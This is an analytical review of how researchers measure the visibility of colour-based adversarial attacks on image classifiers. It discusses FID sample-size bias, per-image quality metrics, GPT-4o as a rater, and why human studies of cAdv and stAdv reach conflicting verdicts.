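Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the distance measured with N generated images is roughly

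FD_N = FD_∞ + K/N

where FD_∞ is the distance for an unlimited number of images and K depends on the generator. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) gives a sense of the size of the error. It compares two sets of real photos from the same collection, which should have a distance of about zero. With 10,000 photos the measured distance was still about 8 and falling. The paper warns that such distances are comparable only when they come from equal numbers of images. Stein and colleagues used 50,000 images per set, about 18 times as many as NCF produced and over 200 times as many as AdvPP produced.

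If the altered images were no different from real photos and K were the same for every attack, the distance multiplied by the number of images would also be the same for every attack. For NCF, cAdv, SemAdv and AdvPP, this product is between 402,000 and 561,000, even though the distances differ almost 13-fold. Set size could therefore explain most of the differences among these four. The products for DiffAttack and ACA are about twice as large, so their images are probably further from real photos. This check is rough because the formula works best for much larger sets.

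Set size also affects some of the neighbourhood scores. NCF succeeded on 92% of the photos, so the altered set contains a recoloured version of nearly every real photo, which raises recall and coverage. AdvPP altered only 8% of the photos.

AdvPP's coverage was nevertheless 98.3%, which is impossible if the comparison included all 2,966 real photos. Its 241 images would have to fall in at least 12 neighbourhoods each on average, but its density score corresponds to only about 7. The software presumably drew a smaller sample of real photos to match the size of each altered set. If so, only about 20 of AdvPP's 241 images would have their originals in the comparison, compared with over 2,500 of NCF's 2,735. That overlap would also raise NCF's precision.

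NCF received the full five points each for Fréchet distance, precision, recall and coverage. Without those four scores, SemAdv leads with 15 points, followed by AdvPP with 13, NCF with 11, DiffAttack with 9, and cAdv and ACA with 6 each. The rank correlation with viewers' ratings changes from −0.55 to about +0.5. Six attacks are too few for either correlation to be reliable, but the change shows that the automatic ranking runs opposite to the viewers' because of the scores most sensitive to set size.

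The ranking has no simple fix. Using 241 images from every attack would remove the most obvious unfairness, but K would still differ between attacks. Chong and Forsyth found that even two generators of identical design could change order depending on the number of images used. They recommend measuring the distance at several set sizes and extrapolating to infinity, but the extrapolation would be unreliable with a few hundred images. Comparing each altered set with its own original photos would be a better start, since an attack that changed nothing would then score exactly zero.

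### Why a fairer distance would still miss bad colours

Kernel distance compares how similar pictures are within each of two sets with how similar they are across the sets. *Demystifying MMD GANs* describes how to estimate it without bias from set size. In SCOOTER, the two smallest sets had the lowest kernel distances, so their size evidently did not raise their scores. But DiffAttack's kernel distance was six times NCF's, even though viewers found NCF's images more obviously modified.

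The features are probably part of the reason. Many networks learn from unlabelled photos by giving similar features to randomly altered copies of the same photo. Stein and colleagues point out that this can make a network insensitive to those alterations, which commonly include random colour changes, as in DINOv2's training. Such a network is good at recognising a lizard in odd lighting, but its features may barely change when an attack turns the lizard red.

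Fazlija and colleagues conclude that their result reinforces the earlier warning about automatic scores, but it does so only in part. Stein and colleagues found that Fréchet distance with DINOv2 agreed well with people's judgments, but they tested it on much larger sets of generated images. SCOOTER's result suggests that this agreement does not carry over to a few hundred recoloured photos.

Image resizing may also have affected the Fréchet distances. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) reports that differences in how software resizes pictures can change these distances drastically. SCOOTER's real photos keep their original dimensions, but AdvPP produces images of 256 × 256 pixels and DiffAttack produces images of 224 × 224.

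### Scores for single images

Full-reference metrics avoid the problem of set size because they score each altered image against its own original. Fazlija and colleagues tested 15 of them, including SSIM and LPIPS. None was a colour-difference formula, so the study does not show how CIEDE2000 would have done.

The simplest was PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio):

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the average squared change in the colour values, so PSNR is the L2 norm on a different scale, with higher values for smaller changes. If the beige wall from the earlier example fills half the photo and turns blue-grey, MSE is 300 and PSNR is 23.4. The version with coloured speckle has the same MSE and PSNR.

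Other scores rely on neural networks. PieAPP was trained on people's choices between pairs of distorted images, according to *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025). TOPIQ compares the features of the two images at several levels of a network. It starts with the levels that respond to whole objects and uses them to identify the regions that matter most when it compares finer detail. IQA-PyTorch, the software library that SCOOTER used, includes full-reference versions of TOPIQ trained on KADID and PIPAL, two collections of distorted images with human quality scores (*Source code for pyiqa.archs.topiq_arch*).

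For each attack, the researchers averaged each altered image's ratings and calculated the rank correlation between these averages and each metric. A positive value means viewers tended to rate an image as more real when it was closer to its original by that metric.

| Attack | Images with ratings | Ratings per image | Best metric | Its correlation | TOPIQ's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
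| SemAdv | 422 | 8.8 | TOPIQ | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| cAdv | 893 | 3.4 | PieAPP | 0.169 | −0.057 |
| NCF | 1,839 | 1.7 | PSNR | 0.149 | 0.127 |
| AdvPP | 241 | 10.4 | TOPIQ | 0.097 | 0.097 |

TOPIQ's correlation of 0.459 with the ratings for SemAdv is the only respectable result. If scores and ratings follow roughly bell-shaped curves, TOPIQ would pick the more natural-looking of two SemAdv images about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best metrics for cAdv and NCF would do so about 56% and 55% of the time. These figures overstate how useful the metrics are, because each comes from the best of 15 metrics, and a different metric was best for each colour attack. Someone testing a new attack would not know in advance which metric to trust.

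SemAdv may be easier because its random shifts range from faded greys to completely different hues, so the size of the change partly indicates how odd the picture looks. SSIM did worst on SemAdv, with a correlation of 0.071, which is unsurprising because it penalises smooth colour changes only lightly.

### How much noisy ratings matter

Some of the weak correlations are due to having so few ratings per image. Most NCF images that were rated at all had only one or two ratings. An image that happened to be shown to a lenient viewer could average −1, while an equally odd one shown to a strict viewer could average −2. Even a perfect metric could not predict this difference, because it depends on who saw each image.

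A standard formula estimates the size of this effect. Suppose a share s of the variation between individual ratings comes from real differences between images, and the rest comes from differences between viewers and chance. The reliability of an average of k ratings is then

R = ks / (1 + (k − 1)s)

and the observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by √R. The published averages do not reveal s, so the table tries two values:

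| Attack | Observed correlation | Corrected, if s is 30% | Corrected, if s is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| cAdv | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| NCF | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| AdvPP | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

For NCF and cAdv, s is probably towards the low end, because their ratings are bunched at the bottom of the scale. At least 69% of NCF's ratings were "definitely modified", so more than half of its rated images probably averaged exactly −2. With these ties alone, the correlation could still reach about 0.9. The bigger problem is that if nearly every image looks badly modified, a metric has few real differences to predict, and chance has more influence on the images' order.

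Noise in the ratings does not fully explain the metrics' poor results, because they also failed on AdvPP, where the ratings were fairly reliable. AdvPP's images had more than ten ratings each, and their average of −0.52 is far from the bottom of the scale, yet the highest correlation was 0.097. With 241 images, an unrelated metric would often score that high by chance, and the best of 15 would almost certainly come close. The strongest correlation was negative, at −0.156, for a variant of SSIM. AdvPP is not a colour attack, so this result provides little evidence about colour.

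Some mismatch was also to be expected because the metrics compared each image with an original that viewers rarely saw.

### GPT-4o as a viewer

Like SCOOTER's participants, GPT-4o rated each image without seeing the original. Fazlija and colleagues turned the participants' instructions into a text prompt, sent one image per request, and asked only for a rating from −2 to +2. GPT-4o gave real photos an average rating of 1.81 and placed 96% of them on the "real" side of the scale.

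| Attack | GPT-4o's average rating | GPT-4o's gap from real photos | Viewers' gap | Share GPT-4o rated as modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | −0.91 | 2.71 | 1.98 | 89% |
| cAdv | −1.41 | 3.22 | 2.59 | 90% |
| NCF | −1.50 | 3.31 | 2.72 | 95% |
| DiffAttack | −1.51 | 3.32 | 2.39 | 89% |
| ACA | −0.63 | 2.44 | 1.87 | 61% |
| AdvPP | 0.50 | 1.31 | 1.11 | 29% |

SCOOTER seems too pessimistic about GPT-4o, which it calls a rough first approximation. It stresses GPT-4o's failures on ACA and especially AdvPP, where the model caught fewer than three images in ten. But GPT-4o's gaps correlate at 0.97 with the viewers' gaps, or 0.93 without AdvPP, and it put the three colour attacks in the same order as viewers did. All six of its gaps were far larger than SCOOTER's margin of 0.2, so a researcher relying on GPT-4o alone would have reached the right verdict on every attack.

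GPT-4o does poorly on AdvPP mostly because it is cautious and rarely rates any image as something other than real. It did so for 29% of AdvPP images, about seven times the 4% rate for untouched photos. Treating these figures as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate gives a d′ of about 1.2, which is moderate sensitivity.

GPT-4o's ratings are easier to compare between attacks than people's ratings because GPT-4o rates each image in a separate request, so the other images cannot affect its rating. In a human study, the fakes affect how people judge the real photos. Stein and colleagues found that participants mistook 15% of real ImageNet photos for fakes when the other images came from one of the weakest generators, but 33% when they came from the strongest.

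The test was also cheap. Rating 2,966 altered images costs about $4.90, a sixtieth of the $293 for a SCOOTER study. At the same price per image, rating all 9,890 real and altered images would cost about $16.

The GPT-4o comparison uses only six averages, so it does not show whether GPT-4o and viewers objected to the same images. The researchers also tested only whether GPT-4o could detect editing. A prompt about sharing a photo with friends might have produced a different ranking.

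GPT-4o dates from 2024 and much stronger models have since replaced it. Its misses on AdvPP are therefore weak evidence about what a current model would overlook. Researchers are also still developing specialised judges, such as *MIEScore* (2026), which aims to score edited images in line with human judgement. SCOOTER's images and ratings are public, so it would be easy to test a newer judge on them.

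Such a test should reward a model for agreeing with viewers, not just for detecting altered images. A model that caught every altered image would work well as a forensic tool but poorly as a substitute for people, because it would also flag changes that nobody notices. SemAdv and AdvPP would be the best attacks to start with, since each of their images has enough ratings to show whether a model flags the same pictures that viewers find odd.

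## Why studies of the same attack reach opposite verdicts

Three studies of cAdv, an attack that recolours photos with a colourisation network, produced very different results. In its inventors' study, workers chose its images almost as often as real photos. In the sharing study, workers preferred its images to those from three rival colour attacks. In SCOOTER, viewers mostly rated its images "definitely modified".

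The sharing result doesn't contradict either of the others. Workers in that study chose only between altered images, and SCOOTER tested none of the three rival methods, so cAdv's images could be the most acceptable of the four and still look obviously modified. The conflict is between the results of Bhattad and colleagues, who invented cAdv, and those of Fazlija and colleagues, who ran SCOOTER.

| | cAdv's own study | Sharing study | SCOOTER |
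|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which image is realistic? | Which altered image is more acceptable to share? | How modified or real does this image look? |
| Original photo | Beside the altered image, by the study's description, though many pairs probably showed different photos | Above every pair | Not shown alongside |
| Viewing time | 3 seconds, then up to 5 minutes to answer | No limit reported | Own pace, about 6 seconds on average |
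| Teaching | None reported | None reported | A page of examples and six practice pairs |
| Screening | Minimum of 30 seconds for the task | Checks with identical pairs | Colour vision, practice pairs and attention checks |
| Victim model | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Ordinary Inception-V3 | Noise-hardened ResNet-50 |
| Goal of the attack | One particular wrong label | Any wrong label | Any wrong label |
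| cAdv setting | k = 1, 2, 4 and 8 | k = 2 | k = 4 |
| Result for cAdv | Chosen in 42.7% to 47.6% of pairs | Chosen over its rivals in 56%, 68% and 74% of pairs | Average of −1.67, against 0.92 for real photos |

Different settings do not explain the conflict, because SCOOTER used the one that cAdv's inventors preferred. Fazlija and colleagues describe their setting as four segments that the attack modifies, whereas k is the number of clusters that supply hints in their true colours. There are eight clusters in total, so both descriptions mean that four are modified and four supply hints. At this setting, workers in the original study chose cAdv's image 47.3% of the time.

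### How large the disagreement is

SCOOTER's ratings can be converted into a rough prediction for a paired test. The ratings of cAdv's images had a standard deviation of 0.83, and those of real photos had one of 1.23. Dividing the gap between the averages by the typical spread gives

2.59 / √[(0.83² + 1.23²)/2] ≈ 2.5

If the ratings followed bell curves, a SCOOTER viewer comparing a random cAdv image with a random real photo would pick the real one about 96% of the time. The five-point scale produces many ties, so a little over 90% is a safer estimate. In cAdv's own study, viewers picked the real photo 52.7% of the time. Using paired choices instead of ratings cannot explain a difference this big.

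Careless workers explain some of the disagreement. Bhattad and colleagues also tested deliberately strong noise, whose largest change averaged about a third of the full colour range, and workers still chose the noisy image 33.2% of the time. In the worst case, all of those choices were random clicks, which would mean about two-thirds of all answers were random. Attentive workers would then have chosen cAdv's images about 42% of the time at k = 4. SCOOTER's ratings imply less than 10%, so carelessness doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

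### The original photo and the subject

Viewers who see the original image should judge more strictly, because they can look for differences. According to the studies' own descriptions, workers in cAdv's study saw the original, while SCOOTER's viewers rarely did. That should have made SCOOTER's ratings more lenient, so it can't explain why they were harsher.

The advantage was probably small, though, because many pairs seem to have shown different photos. At k = 4, workers chose cAdv's pictures of merganser ducks 65% of the time and of photocopiers 30% of the time. The two faint-noise attacks averaged about 72% and 33% for the same objects. Across all ten types of object, cAdv's scores and these averages have a correlation of 0.97. The subject of the photo apparently influenced workers far more than cAdv's colours did.

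The real and altered images that SCOOTER's viewers rated also usually showed different scenes, but the viewers still told the two kinds apart easily. Using different scenes is therefore a problem only if workers have no clear idea of what to judge, so the question and the instructions are more likely causes of the opposite verdicts.

### Three seconds or six

More viewing time should help people find faults, so SCOOTER's participants should judge the images more harshly. But the difference in time is smaller than it looks, because SCOOTER's six seconds include deciding and clicking, while cAdv's three seconds cover only the time the pictures were on the screen.

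The best evidence on timing comes from research on image generators. *HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) showed people real and generated images one at a time and asked whether each was real. In the timed version, each image appeared for between 0.1 and 1 second, followed by distorted images to stop people from using an afterimage. The display time fell after correct answers and rose after mistakes, until it settled near the shortest time at which people could do the task. The untimed version measured how often people were wrong.

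Both versions ranked six sets of generated faces in the same order. On average, people needed from about 0.1 seconds for the worst generators to 0.44 seconds for the best. Three seconds should therefore be plenty for spotting a badly coloured face, although subtle colour changes in a cluttered scene may take longer.

Viewing time can affect how many fakes people catch even when the timed and untimed tests produce the same ranking. But with unlimited time, people still misjudged the most convincing set of faces 50.7% of the time, no better than guessing. People in the timed test apparently learned to recognise some of the same generator's faces in under half a second. They had about an hour of practice and were told after every image whether they were right, while the untimed test took ten minutes. Practice may have mattered more than viewing time.

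SCOOTER's data also give little reason to attribute the difference to the extra seconds, since faster participants tended to do better. This is weak evidence because people who are good at the task may need less time. Nobody has shown the same recoloured images for three and six seconds to comparable groups, so the effect of viewing time on how people judge colour attacks has only been inferred.

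### A similar conflict over stAdv

stAdv, which bends pictures by moving their pixels, has also had contradictory results. Xiao and colleagues showed each altered image beside its original for two seconds, and people chose the altered one as more realistic 47% of the time. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *SSTA*, asked whether images were the same as the original next to them. They gave the 20 or so participants 100 seconds per image and let them zoom in. Participants noticed a change in over 90% of their judgements of stAdv's images.

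The extra time and the zoom may not fully explain the change, because the images were different too. Liu and colleagues' stAdv images scored 0.160 on LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure distance from the original. In the earlier chroma-shift study by Aydin and colleagues, stAdv scored 0.021, and people who had no time limit called 49.5% of its images distorted.

Both studies tested Chroma-shift, so its results can be compared. Its LPIPS score was 0.009 in the earlier study and 0.014 in the later one, and the share of its images that people flagged rose only from 22.5% to just over 30%. If long viewing and zooming made a huge difference, this share should have risen much more. The most likely explanation is that Liu and colleagues' version of stAdv distorted the pictures far more strongly. They were promoting a rival attack and had little incentive to find the settings that made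 stAdv look best.

### "Realistic" or "modified"

A warm filter on a beach photo leaves the scene looking realistic, but SCOOTER's instructions count it as a modification, which pushes SCOOTER towards a harsher result. cAdv's question is also more ambiguous, because "realistic" could refer to the colours, the lighting or the whole scene. Duan and colleagues' question for AdvCam, whether images were "natural and realistic", is similarly ambiguous. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody has asked people to judge both modification and realism in the same recoloured images.

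Television engineers have long used a scale that separates visible changes from objectionable ones, found in ITU-R BT.500, the International Telecommunication Union's recommendations for testing picture quality with viewers. Viewers see the original and then the altered version, and rate the change as imperceptible, perceptible but not annoying, slightly annoying, annoying or very annoying. A repainted wall could be rated perceptible but not annoying, while a green face would probably be rated annoying or very annoying. The scale would record what SCOOTER was meant to measure and part of what the sharing study was meant to measure. It would not show whether viewers who hadn't seen the original would suspect that the image had been altered.

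### Teaching viewers what to look for

SCOOTER's viewers had also just learned what edited photos look like. The instructions list partial recolouring as a modification and mention "inconsistent coloring" as a possible subtle sign. The practice images included inconsistently recoloured photos, which Fazlija and colleagues made with an online photo editor. They used no images from any attack, so that practice would not favour one method. Even so, the examples probably helped viewers recognise cAdv's images in particular, because distinct patches of colour are its most typical fault.

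ITU-R BT.500 also recommends telling viewers which kinds of fault they are likely to see. This is sensible when engineers want a sensitive test of a broadcasting system, but less suitable for estimating what ordinary people would notice without being told what to look for.

No one has measured the effect of this teaching either. SCOOTER's experiment with a looser practice requirement changed who could continue, but everyone had already read the instructions. A better experiment would show the published cAdv images to four groups. Two would rate how realistic each image looks and two would rate how modified it looks, with only one group in each pair reading the page of examples. At SCOOTER's price of about $293 per group, this would cost roughly $1,170. Because every group would see the same images, the attack's settings could not explain any difference between groups.

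### Colour vision and other screening

Colour-blind viewers may miss changes that others see, so screening them out should make an attack look slightly worse on average. Roughly 8% of men and 0.5% of women of northern European descent have a red-green colour deficiency, or about 4% of a group with equal numbers of men and women. Even if 4% of the participants in cAdv's study had been colour-blind and all of them had guessed, excluding them would have lowered the score at k = 4 only from 0.473 to about 0.472.

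Fazlija and colleagues measured the effect of their practice pairs, and adding back seven people who narrowly failed hardly changed cAdv's average. Zhou and colleagues also screened participants, requiring them to classify at least 65% of both real and generated images correctly before the main test. Screening reduces random answers but makes the participants less representative of the general public.

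### What the attack had to achieve

A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is usually much harder than an untargeted attack, where any wrong label counts. When Bhattad and colleagues ran SemAdv as a targeted attack, it succeeded on only 1.2% of ImageNet photos. *Natural Color Fool* tested SemAdv as an untargeted attack, and it fooled ordinary classifiers on at least 78% of photos.

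cAdv's own study used targeted attacks, which should have required stronger colours. The attack also continued after it first reached the target label, until the classifier's confidence had nearly stopped changing. Both choices should have made the images look worse than SCOOTER's, so they make the conflict harder to explain.

SCOOTER's hardened classifier could have had the opposite effect if it forced cAdv to recolour images more heavily. Nobody has tested this on viewers, but noise-hardening seems to give little protection against colour changes, and cAdv's own study supports this. At k = 4, images made to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 also fooled another ordinary classifier 14.1% of the time and a noise-hardened version of that classifier 12.5% of the time, although the attack targeted neither directly.

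Zhao and colleagues tested AdvCF against hardened classifiers, using small photos. Assuming that photos a classifier already got wrong stayed wrong, AdvCF fooled an ordinary classifier on about 93% of the photos it had originally labelled correctly and a noise-hardened one on about 81%. For a classifier trained on AdvCF's own images, the figure was only about 38%, and the researchers' examples show that fooling it generally took stronger colour changes. The 81% figure is more relevant to SCOOTER, whose classifier had also trained on noise. It suggests that such training makes the attack somewhat harder, but probably not enough to turn nearly unnoticeable recolouring into obvious recolouring.

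Image size is another possible cause. cAdv's images are always 224 × 224 pixels, but SCOOTER's real photos mostly kept their original dimensions. If viewers saw small, square cAdv images among larger photos of various shapes, they could have learned to recognise them without looking at the colours. However, the instructions told viewers that real photos might be low quality, which would have weakened this clue. This explanation is easy to investigate using SCOOTER's published images.

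The studies probably disagree mainly because participants were asked different questions and given different instructions, with careless workers and stronger colours adding to the conflict. Colour-vision screening almost certainly mattered little. The studies changed several things at once and used different images, so the evidence isn't good enough to show more precisely how much each cause contributed.

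### What all three studies have in common

All three studies showed viewers only images that had fooled a classifier. This matters little for cAdv's own study, where the attack succeeded on more than 99% of photos. The other two studies left out most of their photos, which could have made cAdv's images look either better or worse.

None of the researchers controlled the screens. ITU-R BT.500 specifies screen brightness, room lighting and viewing position, and recommends testing viewers' eyesight and colour vision beforehand. SCOOTER's instructions about screens are a weak substitute because nobody can check that people follow them. The reports of the other two studies mention no such instructions.

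Poor screens probably add more noise than bias to the results, because each person sees all the images on the same screen. But a dim display could still favour an attack by making dark patches of colour hard to see. A laboratory study would avoid these problems but would be less like everyday life, where most people see photos on ordinary phones and computers.

The most important limitation these studies share is that every participant had a reason to inspect the pictures. Workers in cAdv's study had to pick the realistic image, which implied that the other was not. Workers in the sharing study compared two versions with the original, and SCOOTER's viewers were competing for places on a leaderboard. Someone scrolling past a holiday photo has no such task. They may not look at the wall behind the people, and if they do notice an odd colour, they can easily put it down to a filter or bad lighting.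 Altered images are also much rarer in everyday life, which can change how readily people call an image modified.
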